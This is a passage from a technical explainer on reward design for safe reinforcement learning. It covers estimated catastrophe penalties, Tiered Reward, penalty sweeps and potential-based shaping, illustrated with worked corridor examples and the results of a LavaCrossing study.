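The guarantee does not fully cover this algorithm. Nobody knows the true H for these robots, so 10 may be too short. The theory also evaluates each action by the worst result the learned models predict. The algorithm uses an average across models instead, because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

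### A penalty that the agent estimates

A designer who knows neither H nor the risks can let the agent estimate the penalty during training. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) track the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated for any state, where a state's value is the return the agent expects from there. The penalty for an unsafe move is the difference between these two values, and the designer has no new setting to tune.

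The rule comes from an earlier, more ambitious theory. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest penalty that makes the agent minimize the probability of a catastrophe, whatever the task reward. They called it the Minmax penalty and claimed to have found its exact value. They used the difference between the extreme values as a practical estimate of this penalty. In the 2026 paper, that difference is the method itself, and the abstract no longer claims an exact value.

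The 2023 formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter is the longest average time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. Controllability is meant to measure how much the agent's choices affect its safety. To calculate it, one takes two policies, finds the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and records that difference. Controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. The Minmax penalty is then

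(r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability.

A large diameter raises the required penalty because the agent may have to take many steps that reduce its reward to stay safe. Low controllability also raises it because when a careful choice reduces the risk only slightly, the penalty must be larger to make that choice worthwhile.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small example called the chain-walk. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state and the other to a middle state one step from the goal. Each step earns −1. Without noise, walking to the goal returns −2 and stepping into the unsafe state returns −1, so the agent prefers the unsafe state unless the reward for entering it is below −2. This is the same break-even as in the choice between lava and a distant goal. The diameter is 2 and controllability is 1, so the formula gives exactly 2.

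The noise level p is the probability that a move from the start has the opposite effect, and also that the agent gets stuck in the middle state for another step. Calculating the returns directly gives the smallest penalty that makes the safer action best. This penalty is the total deducted for entering the unsafe state, including the deduction for that step.

| Noise level p | Penalty needed | Minmax formula |
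|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 3.33 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 12.5 |

The formula gives a large enough penalty in every row, but it gives the smallest sufficient one only when there is no noise. At p = 0.4, the penalty is almost four times as large as necessary. The results in the 2023 paper also contradict the claim that the value is exact. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that when p was close to 0.5, dividing by controllability without multiplying by the diameter still gave safe policies. That penalty is smaller than the minimum in their theorem.

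A more basic problem is that the definition of controllability fails when two different policies are equally safe from every state. The smallest difference between policies is then zero, and the formula divides by zero. This happens in the lava walk without slips, where the direct route and the detour both reach the goal with certainty, and even in the chain-walk, where both actions have the same effect in the middle state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues count only two policies as relevant in the chain-walk, which avoids the problem there but leaves the definition unchanged. Comparing only policies that differ in safety would avoid the division by zero. The resulting penalty would probably still be sufficient for ordinary rewards, but it would not be the smallest sufficient penalty.

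In a later poster on *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues weaken their earlier claim by replacing the exact value with a lower and an upper bound. They also state that estimating the true Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every environment.

### How well the estimate works

The estimated penalty grows when the agent keeps dying. Suppose the best state is worth 1, and the worst state has a 20% chance of leading to lava and an average return of −1 from everything else. The penalty settles at 2.5, because the worst state is then worth −1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = −1.5, which is 2.5 below the best state. With a 50% chance of lava, it settles at 4. If the agent walks into the lava every time, the penalty keeps rising until the agent changes its behavior.

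The 2023 algorithm can raise the penalty during training but never lower it, because it keeps the most extreme values seen so far. A single bad estimate from a neural network can therefore leave the agent with too large a penalty for the rest of the run.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with lava and a wall. The reward was +1 for the goal and −0.1 per step, and the slip probability was 0.25. They trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. For comparison, they trained agents with fixed rewards between 0 and −5 for entering the lava. Across this range, entering the lava instead of reaching the goal reduces the total reward by as much as roughly 10 to 60 extra steps would.

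Agents with small penalties entered the lava more often, and agents with large penalties took longer to learn. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers varied the slip probability from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned a larger penalty on the more slippery boards. It also failed more often there, because it started next to the lava and no penalty could prevent every slip.

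The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a goal among several hazards, and a new goal appeared each time it succeeded. Touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added the estimated penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm for training neural networks by reinforcement learning. They compared this version with plain TRPO and with two methods that limit the expected number of violations, setting the limit to zero for both.

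The agent with the estimated penalty failed far less often than the other three but earned lower returns. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the lower returns to the reward for moving towards the goal, which favours direct routes, and argue that the agent still learned the task. The difference in returns may understate the loss, because the other agents collected more reward even though their episodes usually ended early. The safer agent must therefore have made much less progress per step.

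The theory may explain part of this, because it covers only policies that are certain to reach the goal or an unsafe state eventually, which excludes standing still. In Safety Gym, episodes end after 1,000 steps, and an agent can avoid every hazard by waiting. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents became very risk-averse, and they suggest a smaller multiple of the penalty for less serious outcomes, though the designer would then have to choose a number again.

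They also tried a simpler Safety Gym task with one large hazard, where random actions had little effect on failures or returns. It is unclear how many times they ran the harder test, because the 2023 paper reports averages over ten runs but the code page, *rosarl* by geraudnt, lists three random seeds for the paper's experiments.

### Ranking policies without setting a price

A designer may not know how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a catastrophe but still be sure that some policies are bad. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) built a method on this idea in *Tiered Reward*. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on one of the two. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it.

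Their condition for three kinds of state is

obstacle reward < background reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward.

The background reward is what the agent receives on every ordinary step, so the middle term is the return from never reaching the goal or an obstacle. Reaching the goal has to be better than this, and hitting an obstacle has to be worse. Zhou and colleagues proved that any reward satisfying this condition gives a Pareto-optimal policy, regardless of the environment's transition dynamics.

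The lava walk barely satisfies the condition when γ = 0.99, c = 0.01 and P = 1, since wandering forever returns −1 and entering the lava returns −1.01. Any P of 0.99 or less would violate the condition, which matches the threshold found earlier when comparing lava with a timeout.

Ranking lava below an ordinary step, and an ordinary step below the goal, is not enough to produce a good policy. In the textbook grid, with γ = 0.9, Zhou and colleagues consider rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary step and 0 for the goal. Wandering forever then returns −9, so the agent does better by ending the episode in lava. The resulting policy is dominated, meaning that another policy would both reach the goal more reliably and avoid lava better. They drew 1,000 random sets of rewards that kept this order, and 90.5% produced a dominated policy. That percentage depends on how the rewards are drawn,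 and designers usually choose a much smaller step penalty than 0.9.

A Tiered Reward does not determine how large the penalty for a catastrophe should be. In the slippery lava walk, the direct route reaches the goal sooner, but the agent ends up in the lava less often on the detour, so neither route dominates the other. If every route is risky, standing still is also Pareto-optimal, because no other policy has zero risk. A lava reward of −1,000 satisfies the Tiered Reward condition and makes the agent stand still.

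Zhou and colleagues extend the method to tasks with intermediate goals by giving each stage its own tier. They report faster learning than with a plain penalty of 1 per step. But at γ = 0.99, the reward in each tier must be more than 100 times as negative as the reward in the tier above, so with many tiers the rewards would span an enormous range.

### What happens when researchers vary the penalty

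Researchers often choose round numbers. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of 1 and 1,000 for its two comparison agents. A sweep over many values is more informative, and the results depend heavily on the task.

Many robot simulations let the agent continue after a collision. The collision then wastes time, so a penalty on each step already discourages it. In *The One RING* (2024), a study of indoor navigation with many robot shapes, agents learned to avoid some collisions this way. Adding an explicit collision penalty of 0.1 reduced the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of attempts without a collision from 46.9% to 60.6%.

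*Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) reports tests of a range of collision penalties on simulated pedestrians, who also lose speed when they bump into each other. Penalties larger or smaller than about 0.05 made the pedestrians worse at reaching their destinations. A collision penalty can therefore help with the task itself up to a point, because agents that keep colliding get in each other's way.

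The effect can be very different if a collision ends the episode. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm had to reach a target among pillars and lost reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the target. When collisions ended the episode in early trials, agents without an extra penalty for being near a pillar eventually collided in every episode. Crashing may have been the quickest way to stop losing reward, but the researchers did not test that explanation. They instead let the arm pass through the pillars and gave it a penalty of 0.2 for every step inside one.

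*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) also found that the right penalty depends on the task. Its agents had a safeguard that replaced unsafe actions, and the researchers penalized the agents for proposing such actions. Every penalty weight they tried worked on a pendulum task, but only the higher ones worked for a simulated quadrotor. A low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the agent and its goal.

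Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes the most discouraging sweep, in which agents were trained with different weights on a side-effect penalty. The agents were trained in SafeLife, a set of grid tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and change by fixed rules. The agent has to create patterns, remove them or reach an exit without disturbing other patterns. These disturbances are the side effects, and they do not end the episode.

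In the removal task, weights below about 0.35 made little difference. Above that, the agents' performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell almost to zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. No weight gave a good compromise between performance and side effects.

A sudden switch can happen even if the agent always learns the best policy, as in the example where no penalty size makes the careful route optimal. In SafeLife, however, the agents must also have failed to find the best policy for the reward they were given. Just above the threshold, they performed worse and were no safer than agents trained at a lower weight. The policies learned at the lower weight would therefore have earned a higher training return, even at the higher weight. A finer search over weights would not necessarily have fixed this.

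In the creation task, agents either earned moderately high rewards or caused few side effects, but never both. Weights & Biases scored them with a formula that adds 75 times the task reward, adds up to 25 points for finishing early and subtracts 200 times the side effects. Under this formula, an extra 0.01 units of side effects lowers the score as much as 80 extra steps. Every trained agent scored below zero, so an agent that did nothing would have outscored them all.

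The navigation task has fragile green patterns and robust yellow ones, which recover after the agent disturbs them. A safe agent would walk through the yellow region. Larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but the agents did not reliably choose yellow over green at any penalty weight. Changing the discount factor made little difference.

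## Progress bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The progress bonuses that Ng and colleagues proved harmless to the best policy are built from a number Φ(s), called the potential, which the designer gives to every state s. The potential is usually higher closer to the goal. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives an added reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping.

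According to their theorem, a policy is best with the bonus if and only if it is best without it. This holds for any choice of potentials, even one that steers the agent away from the goal. They also show that no other form of bonus can guarantee this to a designer who knows nothing about the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and Ng and colleagues with the partial converse.

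### Why the bonuses cancel

A corridor of four squares is enough to show how this works. The start is at the left end, the goal is at the right end, and there is lava beside the start. The agent never slips, reaching the goal pays 1, and γ is 0.9. The potential of each square is minus its distance to the goal, so the potentials are −3, −2, −1 and 0. The lava ends the episode and also has a potential of 0. Walking to the goal earns three bonuses:

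- Start to second square: 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2
- Second square to third: 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1
- Third square to goal: 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1

Their discounted sum is 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3, which is the potential of the start with its sign reversed. The first bonus contains −1.8 for arriving at the second square. The second bonus subtracts that square's potential again, and after discounting this comes to +1.8. The same thing happens at the third square. For an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, everything in between cancels, and the discounted sum of the bonuses is

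γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot influence this amount because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

The cancellation holds for every path, so it also holds on average when the floor is slippery. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the guarantee therefore also covers agents that see only part of the board. The bonuses also leave the differences between policies unchanged, so a policy that was 0.01 short of the best is still 0.01 short.

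If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials are bounded. Standing still at the start earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 3 over an endless episode. Pacing between the first two squares earns the same total. Without discounting, γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink, so the theorem requires every policy to reach an end state eventually, as Klassen sets out, and that state must have a potential of zero. An agent that can stand still forever breaks this condition unless there is a step limit.

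Stepping into the lava from the start earns 0 + 3 = 3, the same as the three bonuses on the way to the goal. The full training returns are 3 for the lava and 3.81 for the goal. They differ only by the task reward for reaching the goal, which is 0.81 after discounting.

However, the agent receives the 3 as soon as it dies, while the first step towards the goal earns only 1.2. An agent that has not yet learned what follows that step tends to prefer the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar proved that this happens beside any lava square when the potential is minus the shortest-path distance and the goal is more than one step away. In their experiments, this kind of bonus increased deaths early in training.

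### Why the exact form matters

Suppose the designer leaves out γ and pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent still discounts at 0.9. Each step forward now earns 1, and the step into the lava still earns 3. The walk to the goal returns 3.52, so it is still the best choice. But if the goal is five steps away instead of three, the walk returns about 4.75 and stepping into the lava returns 5, so the lava becomes the best choice.

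Grześ (2017) explains this in general terms in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. With this simpler difference, a designer would have to adjust the bonus to the environment's transition probabilities to be sure of keeping the best policy. A designer who knows the environment well can do this, so the theorem does not mean that every other bonus does harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's best policies.

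### Why paying only for progress produces loops

Now suppose the designer gives a bonus of 1 only for steps that bring the agent closer to the goal. Walking to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 in bonuses and 0.81 for the goal, a total of 3.52. An agent that paces between the first two squares earns a bonus on every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. It earns even more, about 5.74, if it walks to the last square before the goal and paces there without ever reaching the goal.

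On any path that returns to its starting point, the potential rises exactly as much as it falls. A potential-based bonus subtracts reward when the potential falls, so the agent gains nothing by going round. A progress-only bonus adds reward for the rises and ignores the falls, so the agent gains from every loop on which the potential changes. The bicycle that rode in circles collected its reward this way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated the gain for LavaCrossing, where a round trip between two neighbouring squares takes six actions because the agent has to turn round before it can walk back. Repeating that trip forever at γ = 0.99 is worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

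A sufficiently small progress bonus does not cause loops in the corridor. If the bonus is b per step forward, an agent one step from the goal gets 1 + b for finishing and about 4.74b for pacing, so finishing is better when b is below about 0.27. At γ = 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.02. Without discounting or a step limit, any positive bonus makes pacing better. Raising γ to give distant rewards more weight could therefore cause an agent to loop under a bonus that was previously harmless.

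### The potential where an episode ends

The sum of the bonuses includes the final state's discounted potential, γᵀΦ(s_T), so the guarantee fails if different endings have different potentials. In Grześ's example, the agent can choose between an ending with a reward of 100 and one with no reward. The designer gives them potentials of 10 and 1,000, and the state before them has a potential of 0. The training rewards are then 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent chooses the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ's rule is to set the potential of an episode's final state to zero.

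Leaving out the bonus on the final step, as Grześ had suggested, does not solve the problem, because the total then depends on the potential of the last state before the end.

This rule is inconvenient for a designer who wants to give lava a very low potential. With a potential of −10 for the lava, stepping into it from the start of the corridor earns 0.9 × (−10) + 3 = −6 instead of 3. This deters the agent only because it is equivalent to a catastrophe penalty of 9. The theorem no longer applies, and the designer again has to worry about the size of the penalty and whether it will make the agent stand still.

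Researchers disagree about whether the potential should be set to zero at a timeout. Grześ sets it to zero because the episode ends there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential because a timeout can happen in any state. In their experiments, the leftover term is at most 0.04 times the largest potential, since 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04.

When the step limit is short, the potential left over at the timeout can change the best policy. Suppose the first three squares of the corridor have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, the goal has 0, and the limit is 10 steps. Reaching the goal returns 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. Waiting on the third square until time runs out returns 0.9¹⁰ × 3 − 1, or about 0.05, so the agent does better by waiting. Setting the potential to zero at the timeout lowers the return from waiting to −1.

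The right choice also depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms treat a timeout as an interruption and add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With these algorithms, the designer should keep the potential at a timeout, because the estimate already accounts for subtracting it later.

### The same effect without a bonus

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a designer using Q-learning can get the same effect without a bonus by adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial Q-value for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, this agent's Q-value estimates change by the same amount at every update as those of an agent that receives the bonus.

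For example, suppose the potentials are −3, −2 and −1, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its new target. The table shows how trying an action once at the start of the corridor changes its estimate.

| | With bonuses | With changed starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0 | −3 |
| After stepping to the second square | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| After stepping into the lava | 1.5 | −1.5 |

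The estimates in the two columns always differ by 3. Because this difference is the same for every action at the start, both agents rank the actions the same way. They therefore behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, as they do in almost all common methods.

The second column also shows why the agent prefers the lava at first. The agent starts with an estimate of −3 for every action. Dying is worth 0, so the estimate for entering the lava rises more than the estimate for stepping towards the goal, because that step leads to a square whose own estimates are still too low. Those estimates can't rise until the agent visits the later squares.

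Wiewiora warns that a poor potential can slow learning, because low starting values can make the search for a goal extremely long. He recommends setting the starting values directly when the agent keeps its estimates in a table. This is harder with a neural network, where changing one estimate also changes others, so the bonus is still useful there.

The equivalence also suggests an ideal potential, the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In the corridor these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every correct step then has a training reward of 0, while standing still at the start earns −0.08 and stepping into the lava earns −0.81. The agent can recognize the best action from the next reward alone. However, a designer who knew all these values would already have solved the task.

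Even this potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tried it on a 25-by-25 grid without lava. With starting Q-values of −1 or 1, the agents did not converge within 100,000 training steps. With starting values of 0, they converged quickly but took longer to become stable. Müller and Kudenko report the best result with a starting value of 0.01, but they argue for a value slightly below zero, so this may be a sign error.

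### Moving all the potentials up or down

Adding the same constant to every potential except those of the end states changes the individual rewards but not the ranking of policies. The next table gives the training reward for each move in the corridor, including the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The last column uses the original potentials divided by 4 and then increased by 1.

| Move | Potentials −3, −2, −1 | Potentials 1, 2, 3 | Potentials 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |
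|---|---|---|---|
| Start to second square | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second square to third | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Third square to goal | 2 | −2 | 0.25 |
| Start into lava | 3 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Standing still at the start | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Whole walk to the goal, discounted | 3.81 | −0.19 | 0.56 |

The whole walk returns 0.81 more than stepping into the lava in every column, as the theorem requires. But with the negative potentials, stepping into the lava earns more than any other single move. Raising the potentials by 4 fixes this but makes the final step into the goal earn −2, so an agent that has just reached the goal for the first time may learn to avoid it. In the last column, the reward for every move has the right sign.

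Müller and Kudenko found that for this to work, the potentials should lie between zero and the goal reward, assuming the starting Q-values are zero and ordinary steps carry no penalty. If the potentials are below zero, the agent gains from ending the episode anywhere, and if they are above the goal reward, it loses by ending the episode even at the goal.

In long corridors, it is harder to give every move a bonus with the right sign. A step forward gets a positive bonus only if the potential grows by a factor of more than 1/γ, which is about 1.11 at γ = 0.9. If the goal is 20 steps away and the potential rises evenly from 0 towards 1, the step from 0.90 to 0.95 gets a bonus of 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.90 = −0.045. Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal.

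They also tested how the shift interacts with the starting values. When the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, each starting value they tried worked with only one of the shifts. The other combinations did not converge within 250,000 training steps.

The results were less reliable with a reward of −1 for every step. To cancel this reward when the Q-values start at zero and γ is 0.95, the paper's formula lowers every potential by 20. Some runs learned very quickly, and others did not learn at all. The large negative potentials made any end to an episode attractive, including a timeout, and the failed agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. The grid had no lava, but on a board with lava this shift would make entering the lava attractive too.

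### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potentials during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this still leaves the best policy unchanged, although shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the starting Q-values. The potentials cancel only if the agent, when it leaves a state, subtracts the same potential it added when it arrived there.

For example, suppose the agent steps to the second square of the corridor when that square's potential is −2, and the designer then raises the potential to −1. If the next bonus subtracts the new value, it is 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, instead of the 1.1 it would be if it subtracted the old value. The bonuses for the walk then sum to 2.1 instead of 3, so the agent loses 0.9 only because the potential changed while it was on that square.

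In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train simulated robots with changing potentials. A vision language model, which processes both images and text, compares pairs of images and labels the one that shows the task closer to completion. A second model learns potentials from these labels and keeps improving during training. Whenever the second model changes, the researchers recalculate the bonuses for all past steps that the agent is still learning from.

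The potentials also stay between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. A small, inaccurate vision language model can provide the labels because wrong labels make the potentials less helpful but do not change the best policy. If the learned model supplied the whole reward, the same errors could change the task.

Other parts of modern training can also interfere with the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists stored experience, learned value estimates and reward normalization among the factors that affect whether such guarantees hold. Normalization usually divides rewards by a running estimate of their size. If that estimate changes between two steps, the amounts that should cancel no longer match exactly.

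### When the task reward favours the risky route

In the slippery lava walk, the risky direct route is best when the step cost is high enough, and no potential-based bonus can change this. Suppose the designer gives the squares beside the lava a potential of −5 to keep the agent away. The agent loses reward when it steps onto one of these squares and gains it back when it leaves, even if it leaves by slipping into the lava. The designer has to change the step cost or the catastrophe penalty to make the detour the best route.

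The bonus also cannot make up for a reward that gives the agent no reason to reach the goal. Müller and Kudenko's safe range for the potentials exists only if reaching the goal gives more reward than an ordinary step. If an agent receives −1 on every step and nothing extra for the goal, its best policy is still to end the episode anywhere it can, whatever the potentials.

The bonus can still affect which policy the agent learns, because training stops after a limited time and may not find the best one. It can also matter when several policies are equally good. In the lava walk, the direct route and the detour both return 1 if there are no slips, discounting or step cost. The bonus leaves them tied but may determine which one the agent learns first.

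## What distance bonuses did in lava grid worlds

A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can affect how soon the agent finds that policy and how often it enters lava while learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured both effects in 160 training runs on two MiniGrid tasks, with ten runs for each combination of task, bonus and field of view.

SimpleCrossing is the same as LavaCrossing, except that the line across the board is a wall instead of lava. The start and the goal are in opposite corners of the nine-by-nine grid, whose outer squares are walls. The layout changes from episode to episode, so the agent can't memorize a route. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares, or five-by-five in some runs, and has no memory of what it saw earlier. It learns with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values.

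Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried two potentials. One was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring lava and walls, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around them. They divided each distance by its value at the start, so every episode begins with a potential of −1. They also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 on squares next to lava, and they tested the progress-only bonus that made agents go in loops.

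Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) had already used distance bonuses in MiniGrid. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, they trained agents on 77 shaped versions of 33 tasks, using a distance that ignores obstacles. They wanted to predict how much training each task would need, so they did not compare different ways of measuring distance.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar pre-registered their study by writing down the conditions, measures and statistical tests before running each experiment. The pre-registered tests cover the learning score (the area under the success curve, from 0 to 1) and the effect of the field of view. The death rates and the experiments on loops are exploratory, so they are weaker evidence.

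### Most late failures were timeouts

Without a bonus, most episodes in the first 50,000 training steps on LavaCrossing ended in lava, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. After training, agents with the larger view never crossed the lava line in 88% of their timeouts.

When the agents always took their most probable action, the agent was stuck in a loop in every episode that timed out. Actions in MiniGrid have fixed results, so an agent without memory that returns to the same square, facing the same way, will repeat the same actions until time runs out.

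These agents had mostly learned to avoid lava early in a run of three million steps. A designer who looked only at the first 50,000 steps would probably have added a catastrophe penalty, but that would not have helped the agents find the opening. It might even have made it harder to find, because they had to walk right beside lava to go through it.

### Straight lines and shortest paths

The two distances can favour opposite moves. Suppose lava fills the fourth column except for an opening in the second row, and the goal is in the seventh column and seventh row. An agent in the third column and fifth row has gone past the opening and needs to go back up. At γ = 0.99, it earns these bonuses.

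| Move | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Up, towards the opening | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Down, away from the opening | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Right, into the lava | +0.53 | +1.00 |

The straight-line bonus rewards the agent for moving away from the only opening. If the opening were in the sixth row, both bonuses would reward the agent for moving down towards it. The straight-line bonus therefore helps or misleads the agent depending on the layout. Both bonuses are largest when the agent enters the lava, because a negative potential rises to zero when the episode ends.

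The next table gives the results on LavaCrossing. A run counts as never having learned if its final success rate was below 10%. Early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| View and bonus | Learning score | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, none | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| 7×7, straight-line | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
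| 7×7, straight-line, lowered beside lava | 0.47 | 64% | 1 of 10 | 56.3% |
| 7×7, shortest path | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| 7×7, progress only | 0.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| 5×5, none | 0.44 | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| 5×5, straight-line | 0.45 | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| 5×5, shortest path | 0.79 | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

In a pre-registered comparison, agents with the shortest-path bonus learned faster than agents without a bonus. With the larger view, the result is borderline (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the 95% interval for the gain in learning score runs from 0.09 to 0.48. The evidence is stronger with the smaller view (p = 0.007). The bonus also made training more consistent. With the larger view, the standard deviation of the learning score across runs was 0.09 with the bonus and 0.32 without a bonus.

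The straight-line bonus had no detectable effect on learning speed. With the larger view, the interval runs from −0.39 to +0.16, so ten runs per condition can't rule out a moderate benefit or a fairly large harm.

The shortest-path bonus seems to have helped agents find the opening. With the larger view, agents given this bonus timed out without crossing the line in 6% of final test episodes, compared with 23% for the straight-line bonus and about 20% for no bonus. They reached the goal in 93% of episodes, so at most about 1% ended in lava.

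Calculating the shortest path requires a map of the whole board, which the agent never sees. The bonus therefore gives the agent extra information as well as more frequent rewards, and the experiments don't separate these two effects. The designer needs the map only during training, so the method is practical when the agent trains in a simulator.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite a drone study by Zhang and colleagues with a similar result. At the highest flying speed, 9 metres per second, drones succeeded in 43.75% of attempts when the reward used shortest-path distance and in none when it used straight-line distance. However, the study used a different kind of progress reward, so it doesn't test potential-based bonuses.

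The LavaCrossing study is a preprint that covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used standard PPO settings and did not tune them for each bonus. They also normalized rewards during training, so a bonus changes the scale of the task reward the agent receives. The bonuses might compare differently with other settings.

### Why the straight-line bonus caused more deaths

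Both distance bonuses increased early deaths, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted from the reward for entering lava. With the smaller view, the straight-line bonus raised the share of episodes ending in lava by 39 percentage points (interval 30 to 48).

The straight-line bonus may have done so much worse because it keeps agents beside the lava for longer. An agent that has gone past the opening loses reward by going back, and any random move next to lava may take it into the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test this explanation. The size of the reward for entering lava is probably not the reason, because on most squares beside the lava the shortest-path bonus rewards entering it about as much as the straight-line bonus does, or more, as in the example above.

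Lowering the potential beside lava was meant to keep agents away from it, but 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava, compared with 53.3% without the change. The agent loses some bonus when it moves next to lava and regains it when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. In the example, this raises the bonus for stepping into lava from 0.53 to 0.65. The lower potential also discourages the agent from entering the opening, which is next to lava and is the only way through.

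These death rates are per episode, and an agent that learns to reach the goal quickly starts more episodes in the same number of steps, so it has more chances to burn. For example, over 500,000 steps with the larger view, an agent with the shortest-path bonus would burn about 2,900 times if its episodes averaged 50 steps. An agent without a bonus would burn about 750 times over the same period if its episodes averaged 150 steps.

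None of the 20 agents trained with the progress-only bonus on the two tasks learned to reach the goal. They collected about 11 in bonuses in an episode that timed out, compared with at most 2.5 for the potential-based bonus based on the same distance.

### Loops without a known cause

On SimpleCrossing, agents with the larger view reached a learning score of 0.89 without a bonus, and neither potential-based bonus changed that score much. Agents with the smaller view did best without a bonus.

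| Bonus, SimpleCrossing, 5×5 view | Learning score | Final success | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 96% | 0 of 10 |
| Straight-line | 0.82 | 93% | 0 of 10 |
| Shortest path | 0.65 | 68% | 3 of 10 |
| Shortest path, potentials raised by 1 | 0.61 | 76% | 2 of 10 |

The straight-line bonus slowed learning, a pre-registered result and one of the clearest in the study (p = 0.002). The shortest-path bonus lowered the average score more, but this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.22), because seven runs did well and three failed completely. In the failed runs, almost every training episode ran to the 324-step limit, and the trained agents always moved in loops.

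Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the small bonus that an agent earns for staying where it is. At the start, where the potential is −1, turning on the spot earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01. Over 324 steps this adds up to 3.24, while a 20-step walk to the goal earns about 2.04, including the task reward. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out did earn more than successful ones, about 2.5 to 2.8 compared with 2.1. With discounting, however, the walk is worth about 1.78 and turning on the spot only 0.96, so looping was never the best policy. The steady bonus might still have misled PPO, which learns from shorter stretches of an episode.

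To test this, they raised all the potentials by 1 except those of end states, so that staying in place never earned a bonus. The agent still never learned in two of the ten runs, and loops were about as common as before. They concluded that the bonus for staying in place can't be the whole explanation.

However, raising the potentials can teach the agent to avoid the goal, as in the corridor example. The final step into the goal now has a bonus of about −0.92, and the task reward for reaching the goal shrinks with every step taken. The total reward for the final step is therefore positive only if the agent arrives in fewer than 30 steps. An agent that first reaches the goal after 100 steps receives 0.72 − 0.92 = −0.20 for that step. The raised potentials thus break Müller and Kudenko's rule that potentials should stay below the goal reward. The two failures with raised potentials may therefore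 have had a different cause from the original three.

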